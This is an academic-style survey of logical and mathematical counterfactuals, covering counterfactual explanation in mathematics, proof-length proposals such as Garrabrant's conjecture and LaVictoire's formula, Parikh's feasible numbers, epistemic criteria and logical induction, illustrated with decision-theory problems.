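Before Kasirzadeh's paper appeared, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, had extended their account to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. In one of their examples, as Kasirzadeh describes it, the product of any three consecutive numbers, leaving out 0, is divisible by 6 because at least one of the three is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. So if three consecutive numbers did not always include an even one, their product should not always be divisible by 6.

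To evaluate this, they hold fixed as many general principles upstream of the altered fact as they can, and let the facts downstream of it vary. The argument then runs:

1. Take 503, 504 and 505, and suppose that none of them is even.
2. Hold fixed the principle that a product of two numbers is even only if at least one of them is.
3. Then 503 × 504 is not even, and neither is (503 × 504) × 505.
4. A number divisible by 6 must be even, so this product is not divisible by 6.

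Kasirzadeh objects that 504 = 252 × 2 also looks like an upstream fact. A product is even whenever at least one of its factors is. So if we keep 504 = 252 × 2 and suppose that 504 is not even, neither 252 nor 2 can be even, which means that 2 is not divisible by 2. If we deny that 504 is 252 × 2, we have to decide what else it is, and the difficulties with multiplication* return.

Holding the ordinary calculation fixed causes similar trouble. The product of 503, 504 and 505 is 128,023,560, which ends in 0 and is therefore even. If we held that result fixed along with the rule about last digits, the product would still be divisible by 6 and the counterfactual would fail. Baron and colleagues get the answer they want by treating the principle about even products as upstream and the result of the calculation as downstream. This may be natural, since general principles seem to explain particular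 results. But locality requires this judgement about dependence, and the procedure doesn't tell us how to make it.

They also want to hold fixed, as far as possible, the intrinsic properties of the numbers involved. Roughly, a property is intrinsic if two exact duplicates cannot differ in whether they have it. Kasirzadeh complains that nobody has explained what a duplicate of a number would be.

Kasirzadeh finds the example trivial as well, because the conclusion about the product follows immediately from the supposition that none of the three numbers is even. This may count against the example as an explanation, but it is no objection to the counterfactual, which can be true even if its conclusion follows obviously.

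### Are these still the natural numbers?

In *Mathematical counterfactuals with number-theoretic antecedents and extra-mathematical explanation*, Tump (2021) raises a different objection, arguing that the approach changes the structure of the numbers, so the counterfactual is no longer about the natural numbers. Tump adds that linking the antecedent to the consequent also becomes problematic.

In 2017, Baron and colleagues answered a related worry, that someone who supposes that 17 is composite is really imagining that "17" refers to another number. They gave two replies, both taken from discussions of ordinary counterfactuals. The first is that the altered 17 is similar enough to ours to count as 17, since it still comes between 16 and 18 and is still the number of the Star in a tarot deck. The second is that we can stipulate that we are talking about 17, as Saul Kripke said we may stipulate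 that a story about what might have happened to Nixon is about Nixon. They also pointed out that we can ask what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true and what would follow if it were false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but neither seems to be about the meaning of words.

If being prime is part of what makes 17 the number it is, we can't stipulate that it isn't prime. Baron and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but doubt that all of a number's properties are essential to it. Their reply from similarity works quite well for multiplication*, which leaves addition and the order of the numbers alone, so that 13 is still the number after 12. It works badly if we preserve all the laws by swapping 12 and 13 everywhere. The number we call "13" then comes straight after 11 and behaves exactly as 12 does now, so we seem to have changed only the labels.

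Even with multiplication*, it is unclear what we have supposed. The operation already exists in ordinary mathematics, where it maps 2 and 6 to 13 without making 13 composite. Ordinary multiplication, understood as repeated addition, also exists in the altered structure and still maps 2 and 6 to 12. To suppose that 13 is composite, we have to suppose that multiplication* has the role in the world that multiplication has now.

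The cicada example shows how difficult that is. Six consecutive two-year periods last 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 years, which is still 12 because addition has not changed. A predator with a two-year cycle that emerged with the cicadas would therefore appear in years 12 and 14 but not in year 13. Baron and colleagues can say that the fixed correspondence forces time to follow multiplication*. But time would then have to stop following addition, and the change would no longer be confined to one product.

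### Explanations without altered numbers

Some of the later debate concerns explanation more than counterfactuals. In *Challenges Facing Counterfactual Accounts of Explanation in Mathematics*, Lange (2021) assumes that counterfactuals about impossible mathematics can be nontrivially true or false. Lange argues that they still don't capture what makes a proof explanatory, because they make explanation too easy and miss that it runs in one direction. In *Counterfactual scheming*, Baron (2020) likewise argues that the counterfactual approach fails to separate explanatory from non-explanatory uses of mathematics in science, and proposes combining it with a theory on which explanations unify many cases. If these criticisms are right, we might still be able to use the procedure to work out what would be so if 13 were composite, but that would not be enough to explain the cicadas' life cycles.

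Others deny that physical facts depend on mathematical ones. *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2022) argues that attempts to extend the counterfactual theory of explanation to mathematics always violate the theory's core commitments. Fraser (2026), in *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation*, notes that we can establish clear cases of causal dependence by intervening and observing the result. We have no such cases of dependence on mathematics, so we have little idea how it would behave or how to recognise it.

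Fraser instead proposes that mathematics shows that two physical facts must occur together. If a cicada's cycle must last between 12 and 18 years, it overlaps least with shorter cycles if and only if its length is prime. Natural selection explains why the cicadas have a cycle with little overlap, so it also explains why the cycle lasts 13 or 17 years, and this explanation doesn't require imagining 13 with different factors.

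In *Explanations of Mathematical Statements*, Halpern (2025) keeps the impossible suppositions when the fact to be explained is mathematical. On the standard definition, an explanation must give someone information they did not already have. Mathematical facts are true in every causal model, so everyone counts as already knowing them, and they could never explain anything. Halpern therefore adds "impossible possible worlds", in which mathematical facts can be false.

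## Can proof length pick out the real consequences?

The mathematicians who explored what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were false avoided explosion because nobody had yet refuted their supposition. Some researchers have tried to avoid it deliberately by keeping all the axioms of arithmetic and all the classical rules, but counting only the conclusions that have short proofs. If every derivation of nonsense passes through a long refutation of the antecedent, a limit on proof length should exclude the nonsense and admit the sensible consequences.

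### Garrabrant's conjecture

Scott Garrabrant conjectured at a workshop in May 2015 that if the shortest proof of "A implies B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "A implies not-B", then B is a real consequence of A, so B would hold if A did. The participants looked for counterexamples but kept failing to find good ones, and they nicknamed the conjecture the "Trolljecture".

Garrabrant deliberately left it informal. Nobody had a definition of a real consequence, so examples had to take its place. "Much shorter" could mean half as long. Garrabrant did not name a proof system either, because people could then have found trivial counterexamples, such as a sentence that the system can't prove but a stronger one proves in a few lines.

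One of Garrabrant's examples concerns 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain kind can be made true. P is the class of problems that a program can solve reasonably fast, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check reasonably fast. Every NP problem translates into 3SAT, so a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for all of them. "If 3SAT is in P, then P = NP" therefore has a short proof. Nobody knows whether P = NP, but suppose it is false. Then "If 3SAT is in P, then P ≠ NP" is true as a material conditional, but anyone who proved it could combine it with the short proof to prove that P ≠ NP. The conjecture therefore agrees with Garrabrant's intuition that P = NP is a real consequence of "3SAT is in P" and that P ≠ NP is not.

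The same reasoning shows why the conjecture should give explosion resistance. Suppose the shortest refutation of A takes 1,000 lines, and "A implies B" has a proof of 100 lines. A proof of "A implies not-B" must then take about 900 lines or more, because the two proofs together refute A. We can also prove that A implies an unrelated sentence by refuting A and then applying the explosion rule, but this takes about 1,000 lines for both the sentence and its negation. Since neither proof is much shorter than the other, neither the sentence nor its negation counts as a real consequence of A under the conjecture.

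When A is easy to refute, this protection can leave out truths that have only long proofs. Suppose that 52 × 63 were 3126. A few lines of multiplication show that it is actually 3276. Every known proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, is very long. But "if 52 × 63 were 3126, some map would need five colours" has a short proof, which refutes the antecedent and then uses explosion. The opposite conditional has an equally short proof, so the conjecture supports neither. This is not an error, because the conjecture states only a sufficient condition. But if C(A) contains only what the comparison selects, it lacks the four-colour theorem, and one-way locality fails.

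The reader who raised this example thought the supposition should instead imply that 51 × 63 = 3063, by subtracting 63. The conjecture doesn't give that result either, because we can multiply 51 by 63 and get 3213 just as quickly.

### Short proofs from effect to cause

Sam Eisenstat's counterexample to the conjecture is an agent that takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so yields 10. PA proves that if the agent took action 1, the action would yield 0 and PA would be inconsistent. PA has no proof of the opposite, so the conjecture wrongly implies that PA really would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

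In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs below a certain length, which answers the objection that a missing proof has no length to compare. PA can then prove that the agent does not take action 1 by running the search to its end, and so it also proves that action 1 would not pay 0. But every such proof is long. If there were a proof within the limit that the agent does not take action 1, the agent would find it, and because it also proves that action 1 pays 10, the agent would take action 1. The proof that action 1 pays 0 stays short, so the much shorter of the two proofs gives the wrong answer.

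The fare program is a simpler example of the fault. Suppose the two fares are numbers that take a million steps to calculate, with no shortcut, and the train is in fact cheaper. "If the program returns bus, the bus is cheaper" has a short proof, because the code returns "bus" only when the bus is cheaper. Proving "If the program returns bus, the bus is not cheaper" takes the million steps. The conjecture therefore implies that a different output would have changed the fares, which violates locality. A proof of "A implies B" can be short because A brings about B or because B brings about A, and we cannot tell which from its length.

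### Scoring a sentence against its negation

Patrick LaVictoire revived the conjecture after conversations with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire starts from a set of axioms S that includes the antecedent and may be inconsistent. Let d(B) be the length of the shortest proof of B from S. The value of B is:

ν(B) = d(not-B) / (d(not-B) + d(B))

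If S proves B but not its negation, d(not-B) is infinite and B gets the value 1. If S is inconsistent, it proves both, and the sentence with the shorter proof gets the higher value.

Suppose that the shortest proof of a contradiction from S takes 1,000 lines and the shortest proof of B takes 100. A proof of not-B then takes at least 900 lines, because combining it with the proof of B gives a contradiction. The shortest one takes at most 1,001, because we can derive the contradiction first and add one line. The value of B therefore lies between 900/1,000 = 0.90 and 1,001/1,101 ≈ 0.91. If B takes 500 lines and not-B takes about 1,000, the value is only about 2/3.

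No value can reach 0 or 1 when S is inconsistent. If the shortest contradiction takes N lines, the shortest proof of any sentence takes between 1 and N + 1 lines, so every value lies between 1/(N + 2) and (N + 1)/(N + 2). These limits are about 0.001 and 0.999 for N = 1,000, and 0.2 and 0.8 for N = 3. LaVictoire thinks this dependence on N may be an advantage. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is very long, so a mathematician could say with some confidence what mathematics would be like if the theorem were false, but it is hard to say much about mathematics in which 1 + 1 = 3. The fare program with fares of 40 and 55 is closer to the 1 + 1 = 3 case, since we can refute "the program returns bus" in a few lines.

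The formula also prevents two incompatible answers from both getting high values. If two obviously different payoffs both had proofs much shorter than N/2, we could combine the proofs into a contradiction shorter than N. At least one of the proofs must therefore take about N/2 lines or more, so the payoff it proves has a value of at most about 2/3.

LaVictoire mentions one case the formula gets wrong. Before Bertrand Russell found his paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, mathematicians reasoned from axioms for sets that lead to a contradiction in a few steps. Most of their conclusions were sensible, but the formula would have kept every value well away from 1. One commenter suggested measuring how long a particular reasoner takes to find each proof, so that a contradiction nobody has noticed counts as distant.

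LaVictoire's formula handles Eisenstat's original agent well if S contains PA, "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". The payoff of 10 follows almost immediately from the description of the universe, while deriving a payoff of 0 requires first proving Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which makes the proof much longer. LaVictoire conjectured that the formula would pick out the right payoff in all problems of this logical type, provided that S contains enough of the statements "PA is consistent", "PA with that statement added is consistent", and so on.

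### A second counterexample

Eisenstat found a counterexample to this as well, using the stronger axiom that everything PA proves is true. Let X be a sentence of arithmetic such that neither X nor not-X has a proof shorter than some length L, even with the stronger axiom. An agent can take action a or action b:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 0 |
| Action b | 5 | 5 |

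The agent takes action a if PA has a proof shorter than L that action a pays 10, and otherwise takes action b. There is no such proof, so it takes b and receives 5. Now suppose that it takes a:

1. The agent takes a only if its search succeeds, so PA proves that action a pays 10.
2. Everything PA proves is true, so the payoff is 10.

This proof is very short. Deriving a payoff of 0 would require proving not-X, which has no short proof. Eisenstat argues only informally that the extra, inconsistent axiom "the agent takes a" provides no shortcut, but it is hard to see how it could if X is unrelated to the agent. The payoff of 10 therefore gets a value near 1 even when X is false and action a would have given 0. The supposition also yields X itself. If X is false, this is a falsehood outside D(A), so strong explosion resistance and two-way locality both fail.

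LaVictoire accepted that the revised conjecture fails too. In a discussion published with *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals*, Eisenstat said there was nothing deep about the counterexample, because it is easy to produce sentences that are hard to evaluate.

A commenter on LaVictoire's post at first defended the answer of 10, then noticed that the argument again relied on inferring a successful search from an action. But the commenter doubted that we can do without such inferences. Suppose that two programs with different code both check whether some theorem holds and act on the result. We can infer one program's output from the other's only by going back through the theorem. Forbidding that step would prevent an agent in Newcomb's problem from connecting her choice to a predictor who models her with different code, but allowing it makes her choice appear to control the theorem too.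 The commenter preferred to allow it and kept LaVictoire's version as the best candidate. Functional decision theorists face this dilemma, and proof length does not resolve it, because both inferences can be equally short.

The formula may not recommend one box anyway. In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor with limited computing power fills box B only if it can prove, within a fixed number of steps, that the agent takes one box. Another commenter guessed that if we suppose the agent takes one box, the formula gives about 1/2 each to payoffs of $1,000,000 and nothing.

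### Lengths change with the proof system

Mathematicians reuse proven theorems instead of starting every proof from the axioms, and a commenter pointed out that this changes LaVictoire's values. If we add Gödel's theorem to S as an axiom, S proves the same sentences as before, but the proof that Eisenstat's original agent would get 0 becomes much shorter. The right answer's advantage then shrinks or disappears, even though the agent and its universe are unchanged.

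Buss's survey *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* describes an extreme case. We can use a method of William Craig's to replace the axioms of PA with sentences of the form "B and k = k", where k is a number that encodes an ordinary proof of B. A computer can recognise these axioms by decoding k, and B follows from its axiom in a fixed number of lines. If we treat LaVictoire's inconsistent S the same way, every sentence has an equally short proof and every value is about 1/2. We can block this trick by counting symbols instead of lines, since k is enormous when written out in full, but symbol counts depend on the notation.

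Strengthening an ordinary system can also change proof lengths drastically. Buss reports that the logician Rohit Parikh found sentences that PA can prove only at enormous length, although PA has a much shorter proof that they are provable. Adding the axiom that everything PA proves is true, as Eisenstat did, gives such a sentence a short proof.

In *An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, Garrabrant calls this dependence on the proof system an unfortunate property of most definitions based on proof length, and tries to avoid it with a random procedure:

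1. Begin a collection with A alone.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
3. Add it to the collection if it is true and consistent with what is already there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 forever.

The probability of B, supposing A, is the chance that B follows from the finished collection. A must be consistent in pure logic, as "2 + 2 = 5" is. Every run then produces a consistent collection that proves or disproves every sentence, so explosion can't occur.

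Each run effectively chooses one of the maximal sets of truths that cause trouble in belief revision, but it favours simple truths. The true conditional "if 3 + 3 = 6, then 2 + 2 is not 5" would exclude "3 + 3 = 6" if it entered first, but it is longer, so it usually enters later or not at all. Garrabrant hopes that true sentences will generally get high probabilities and that simple proofs will usually carry over, but says that neither is established. No program can carry out step 3 as written, but a program can approximate a similar procedure that replaces arithmetical truth with PA. The results still depend on notation, because it determines which sentences are short.

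Proof length might also supply the direction of influence that surgery needs. *A New Proposal for Logical Counterfactuals* treats a proof of length k as an observation made at time k, so that influence runs only from earlier sentences to later ones. This suits the fare program, since "40 is less than 55" has a shorter proof than "the program returns train". But Eisenstat finds it absurd that there would be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. Daniel Satanove objects that the order describes how a particular reasoner searches for proofs and is not a property of mathematics. A different order, such as one that delays every proof of a sum by one step, would probably work just as well.

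### Counterfactual induction

LaVictoire's values do not add up like probabilities. Suppose that the shortest proof of a contradiction takes N lines, the shortest proof of B takes N/2, and the shortest proof of an unrelated sentence C takes N/3. B then gets a value of about 2/3. Proving "B and C" takes about 5N/6 lines and proving its negation takes about N, so "B and C" gets about 6/11. "B and not-C" gets about 1/4. If B is true, exactly one of these two conjunctions is true, so their probabilities would have to add up to B's, which is about 0.67. Their values add up to about 0.80.

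Counterfactual induction is an attempt to keep using proof lengths while recovering as much of probability theory as possible. It adapts logical induction, which sets probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on sentences. A logical inductor can assign tiny probabilities to false sentences long before it disproves them. Conditioning on such a sentence means dividing by its tiny probability, so traders can distort the resulting conditional probabilities at very little cost. Counterfactual induction therefore assigns a value V(B) directly to each sentence B, under the supposition A.

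The obvious definition divides the length of the shortest disproof of A and B together by the length of the shortest disproof of A. If A takes 1,000 lines to disprove, and A and B together take only 100, B gets 0.1. But if B has nothing to do with A, adding B or not-B may not shorten the disproof at all. Both then get 1, and a sentence and its negation add up to 2. Counterfactual induction keeps the ratio only as an upper limit, and requires five properties:

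- Proof-length limit: V(B) is no greater than the length of the shortest disproof of A and B together, divided by the length of the shortest disproof of A. In the second disproof, we may also assume for free any one sentence that follows from A by the logic of "and", "or" and "not".
- Equivalence: two sentences have the same value if that logic shows them to be equivalent given A.
- Excluded middle: V(B) + V(not-B) = 1.
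- Unitarity: V(A) = 1.
- Subadditivity: V(B or C) is no greater than V(B) + V(C).

Subadditivity reflects proof by cases, since a disproof of B and a disproof of C together disprove "B or C". Such values were expected to exist whenever the logic of "and", "or" and "not" can't refute A by itself, but the proposal contains a proof only for the first four properties.

Values can have all five properties without being probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four events happens, and give the value 1/2 to every statement that this event belongs to a particular group of one, two or three. Each statement and its negation add up to 1, and subadditivity holds. Now consider the four statements that leave out one event each. Every event belongs to three of them, so their probabilities would have to add up to 3, but their values add up to 2. If these values were market prices, a trader could buy one share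 in each statement for a total of 2 and collect 3, for a sure profit of 1.

An agent would have trouble using such values to make decisions. Suppose the agent receives $10, $20, $30 or $40, depending on which of the four events occurs. If we weight each payoff by its value of 1/2 and add the results, as the usual formula for expected utility requires, we get $50, which is more than the agent could receive.

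The five properties give only partial locality. If "not-B" is much easier to refute than A, the proof-length limit makes V(not-B) small, so the truth B gets a high value. If B's proof is much longer than the disproof of A, the limit may allow B any value from 0 to 1. The four-colour theorem, for example, is again unprotected when we suppose that 52 × 63 = 3126.

### Parikh's feasible numbers

Long before Garrabrant's conjecture, Parikh (1971), in *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic*, studied theories that are inconsistent but have no short contradiction. Buss calls them "almost consistent". They add to PA a new word, "feasible", meant for numbers that we could actually reach by counting. Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, lists the main axioms:

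- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- Sums and products of feasible numbers are feasible.
- Every number smaller than a feasible number is feasible.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is some fixed, enormous number.

The induction axioms can't use the word "feasible", because induction would then prove that every number is feasible. The theory is still inconsistent, because we can start at 0 and apply the second axiom until we reach θ. But Parikh proved that if a proof in this theory is short enough compared with θ, and its conclusion doesn't contain the word "feasible", then PA already proves that conclusion. So no proof that short can prove 0 = 1 or any other false statement of ordinary arithmetic.

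θ has to be far larger than one might expect. By the rule for products, the square of a feasible number is feasible. Starting from 2, we get 4, 16, 256 and so on, and after ten squarings we reach 2¹⁰²⁴. If θ were 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a contradiction would therefore take little more than ten steps. Proofs with clever lemmas climb much faster, through towers of exponents, and Carbone shows that Parikh's bound on the length of safe proofs can't be improved. Sazonov (1995), in *On Feasible Numbers*, complains that the excluded number is too large for a realistic theory of feasibility. Sazonov uses a much smaller one, but has to restrict the logic by dropping the cut rule, which lets a proof establish a lemma and then use it.

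If D(A) consists of the sentences that contain "feasible", Parikh's theory comes close to meeting both requirements. Short proofs yield no falsehood outside D(A), and we keep the truths that have short proofs in PA. We lose truths with longer proofs, and we lose deductive closure because we may not keep combining short proofs into longer ones. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, because Bjerring's result rules out a complete set of sentences whose contradictions all take many steps to derive.

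Parikh could protect ordinary arithmetic because "feasible" was a new word that appeared in no axiom of PA. "The program returns bus" contains no new word. PA already links the program's output to the fares, and proofs can use those links in either direction. Parikh could also make the shortest proof of a contradiction longer by choosing a larger θ, whereas a traveller comparing 40 with 55 can't make the comparison harder. Even if every proof of a contradiction were very long, that would not be enough for locality. In Eisenstat's second example, we can make PA's shortest refutation of "the agent takes a" as long as we like by increasing L, but the two-step argument from that supposition to a payoff of 10, and so to X, still works.

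## Is it enough not to know that the hypothesis is false?

DragonGod's epistemic criterion depends on whether the agent has found a refutation of the hypothesis, rather than on how long that refutation is. It counts a logical counterfactual as valid for an agent if and only if the counterfactual is consistent with what the agent knows. DragonGod takes this to mean that the agent considers the antecedent possible, or does not explicitly know it to be false. The same counterfactual can therefore be valid for one agent and invalid for another.

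These wordings mean different things. Anyone who knows the rules of multiplication knows enough to refute "3871 is prime", because 3871 is 7 × 7 × 79. If "consistent" had its usual logical meaning, nobody who can multiply could validly suppose that 3871 is prime, even if they had never thought about the number. DragonGod intends the weaker reading, under which only explicit knowledge counts. An agent knows something explicitly if it already has the answer written out or could write it out with trivial computation.

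### A graph of what one agent knows

DragonGod accepts that surgery on a graph of every valid inference in a formal system fails both requirements, and replaces it with a graph of only what one agent explicitly knows. The agent can add an unsettled sentence as a hypothesis, using special arrows for whatever it infers from it, so that these conclusions don't get mixed up with established facts. DragonGod's example runs as follows:

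1. The agent does not know whether 3871 is prime, so it may suppose that it is.
2. It infers that 11,613, which is 3 × 3871, is not prime.
3. It tries to factorise 3871 and finds 7 × 7 × 79.
4. It cuts the hypothesis away, along with everything that it inferred only from the hypothesis.

The conclusion in step 2 can stay, because 3 × 3871 is not prime whether or not 3871 is. A better example of a conclusion that has to be dropped is "11,613 has exactly four divisors". If 3871 were prime, the divisors would be 1, 3, 3871 and 11,613, but there are actually twelve.

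### How long the protection lasts

DragonGod argues that the agent can't derive arbitrary falsehoods, because it doesn't know that any of its hypotheses is false. In the four-line derivation of explosion, the agent has line 1 but not line 2.

However, the agent could find line 2 by trying to divide 3871 by each prime in turn, and it would succeed with the fourth, 7. It may not even need to divide. Suppose it already knows that 7 × 500 = 3500, that 7 × 53 = 371 and that 3500 + 371 = 3871, but has never put these facts together. All three belong in its graph, and they imply that 7 divides 3871. If C(A) contains the hypothesis, the agent's explicit knowledge and everything that follows from them, it contains every sentence. We can avoid this only by leaving out conclusions that the agent has not yet drawn, so the epistemic criterion gives up deductive closure.

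Discarding the hypothesis once it is refuted is useful because it keeps false conclusions out of the agent's permanent knowledge, but it leaves the agent without an answer to the question it was asking. Careful thought makes this more likely, because working out the consequences of a supposition is a standard way of refuting it.

Under DragonGod's definition, a faster reasoner can validly suppose fewer things. A child might need a few minutes to find a factor of 3871, while a laptop finds one almost instantly. By this definition, the laptop already knows explicitly that 3871 is not prime, so "if 3871 were prime" is valid for the child and invalid for the laptop. The problem is worse for the fare program, because anyone who has read its code can immediately see that it returns "train" for fares of 40 and 55, so they can never validly suppose that it returns "bus".

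### Few arrows, but some in the wrong direction

DragonGod's argument for locality also relies on ignorance. DragonGod argues that the effects of "2 + 2 = 5" spread through arithmetic because we know it is false, whereas we know only a few direct implications of an open statement. DragonGod does not know whether "3871 is prime" implies "2 + 2 = 5", and could not check without doing calculations that would reveal whether 3871 is prime.

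In PA, "3871 is prime" implies every statement, because PA refutes it. The effects of the supposition look local only because the agent has worked out so few of them. One-way locality as originally defined also fails, because C(A) lacks every unaffected truth that the agent doesn't know. A more reasonable definition would require only that the agent keep the unaffected truths it knows, and an agent with DragonGod's graph can do that.

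An agent that does not know the hypothesis is false can still derive unrelated falsehoods from it. If the two fares take a million steps to calculate, the agent does not know which is lower, so it may suppose that the program returns "bus". It then infers from the code that the bus is cheaper, so the supposition about the output changes the fares, as it did under Garrabrant's conjecture. DragonGod's arrows stand for valid inferences, which can run from an effect back to its cause.

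DragonGod intended the criterion mainly for agents working out their own decisions. Such an agent doesn't yet know its output, so it can suppose each possible output in turn. The alternatives become invalid only once it has decided. This works well in Newcomb's problem. The agent supposes that its function returns "two boxes", knows that the predictor examined the same function, and infers that box B is probably empty.

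Not knowing that the hypothesis is false is not enough in the five-and-ten problem. When the agent finds its spurious proof, it has not yet decided, so "A returns 10" is still an admissible hypothesis. The agent then explicitly knows the conditional "if A returns 10, U returns 0" and uses it to reject the ten. If it also noticed the sensible conditional, "if A returns 10, U returns 10", it would refute "A returns 10" and be left with the five. DragonGod's claim that the criterion is enough for this kind of decision is therefore mistaken, at least without an extra rule such as Nesov's.

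### A wrong answer from incomplete knowledge

Eisenstat had considered a similar idea after finding the agent whose action seems to control the consistency of PA. Participants in the 2015 workshop had discussed whether to define counterfactuals relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent, so we would say the action the agent did not take would have yielded 10. Someone who reasons only in PA does not know this, so perhaps a different answer is right for them.

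Eisenstat doubted that this removed the difficulty. If PA only lacked information, one would expect it not to settle the payoff of the untaken action. Instead, PA proves that if the agent took that action, the payoff would be 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Read as a counterfactual, this gives the agent control over a fact it should not be able to affect. A state of knowledge can therefore support a wrong counterfactual, not just fail to support any. One reader tentatively suggested that the agent could consistently believe that its own free choice would make arithmetic inconsistent.

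The original version of Eisenstat's universe is a more serious problem for the epistemic criterion than the example of 3871. In it, PA never refutes the hypothesis that the agent takes the action it actually avoids. Someone who knows only what PA proves can therefore go on supposing the hypothesis forever and never find out that it is false.

### After the answer is known

The criterion also excludes many of the questions that people wanted a theory of logical counterfactuals to answer. "If 2 + 2 were 5" is invalid for nearly everyone. An agent that has taken the train can't ask what would have happened if its program had returned "bus", so it can't review its choice that way. It also can't evaluate the alternatives open to another program once it has worked out what that program does. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure gave an absurd answer about a program that always returns Low. A reasoner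 following the epistemic criterion would give no answer, which is safer but doesn't help anyone who wants to know whether Med would have been better.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how suddenly a supposition can become invalid. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts that mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. But they did not know it, so they could validly suppose it false, and some useful mathematics came from doing so. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that a standard estimate of how many primes lie below a given number, which was too high wherever anyone had checked, is sometimes too low. He proved this separately for the case where the Riemann hypothesis is true and the case where it is false.

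According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November 2026 but did not announce it until 20 November. For those five days, "if the Riemann hypothesis were false" was invalid for Alpöge but still valid for almost everyone else. Few people expected a proof so soon. In a comment quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky said that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

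Littlewood's argument is as sound as before, although half of it now starts from a supposition we know to be impossible. It is hard to believe that this half stopped making sense when the proof was confirmed.

Knowing that something is true is also different from being able to prove it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, accepted the result because a computer had checked it, but told the Associated Press in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) that he did not yet understand it. Under the epistemic criterion, Kontorovich can no longer suppose that the hypothesis is false. Yet he could explore that supposition much as before by setting aside the single fact that the hypothesis is true, because he does not yet have the steps of the proof to combine with the supposition. The criterion is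 therefore too strict in this case. It is also too lenient in the case of 3871, since it allows the child to suppose that 3871 is prime even though a single division would refute this.

An obvious repair is to answer from an earlier state of knowledge. Someone who asks in December what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were false could give the answer they would have given in October. This works for a famous conjecture, because mathematicians spent more than a century learning what depended on it before anyone proved it, but it works less well for a program's output. A reasoner who goes back far enough not to know the output may also not know how the output affects everything else. Demski has raised this objection to agents that refuse to update on logical facts, arguing that we have no reason to trust their beliefs about how source code relates to behaviour.

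### Conditioning on a sentence that is about to be refuted

Uncertain reasoners can also assign probabilities to mathematical claims, as in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). The paper discusses Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if the theorem were false would have talked about elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. After the theorem was proved in 1994, "1 = 2" was an equally correct answer, because of explosion. Garrabrant and colleagues find the earlier answer more reasonable, and they want a good reasoner to give sensible answers even to questions about contradictory situations. A reasoner that followed the epistemic criterion would have stopped answering the question once it knew the theorem had been proved.

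In logical induction, the probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. Roughly, the prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy and limited risk make unlimited profits. To find how likely B would be if A held, we can divide the price of "A and B" by the price of A, as in the usual formula for conditional probability.

There is some reason to expect good results while A is unrefuted. The prices have to allow for the possibility that A is true, and if the refutation takes a long time, the prices of sentences combined with A will probably be sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee of this. If A is refutable, its price tends to 0, and the formula divides by that price.

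Suppose A should have probability 0.0001 and "A and B" should have probability 0.00005, so that B has probability 1/2 given A. If the estimate for "A and B" is off by only 0.00004, the probability of B given A becomes 0.1 or 0.9. The post *Musings on Exploration* cites a theorem about a related estimator, whose possible error also grows as the condition becomes less probable.

The ratio can even exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that has not yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences. It might give the conjunction probability 0.12 and the condition 0.01, which would make the ratio 12. They therefore cap the ratio at 1. When the condition has probability 0, they set every conditional probability to 1, so that B and not-B are both certain. They do this mainly because it simplifies their theorems, but they note that the principle of explosion could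 also justify it.

One of those theorems seems to offer more protection. If we condition a logical inductor (a reasoner whose prices meet the requirement above) on A, the result is a logical inductor for the original theory with A added as an axiom. This is useful if A is consistent with the theory, but if the theory refutes A, the theorem places no constraint on the prices. Under the definition, we value a trader's holdings only in worlds that agree with everything proved so far, and no such worlds remain once A has been refuted. No trader can then count as making unlimited profits, however bad the prices are.

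### Bets that nobody has to settle

Bad conditional prices can also persist because an agent acts on them, as Garrabrant showed with a version of the five-and-ten problem. The agent gets 0.5 for taking the five and 1 for taking the ten, and it chooses by comparing its expected payoffs conditional on each action. Suppose that one trader owns most of the money in the market and bets that the five will pay 0.5 and the ten almost nothing. Each bet is void if the agent does not take that action. The agent sees a higher expected payoff for the five, so it takes the five. The trader was right about the five and its bets about the ten are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

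In this simple case, the agent could prove what taking the ten pays. A commenter noted that the problem disappears if the inductor gives probability 1 to everything already proved and keeps its probabilities consistent with the logic of "and", "or" and "not". But logical induction is meant for problems where the agent can't find such proofs and has to learn from experience, and it can't learn that way about an action it never takes.

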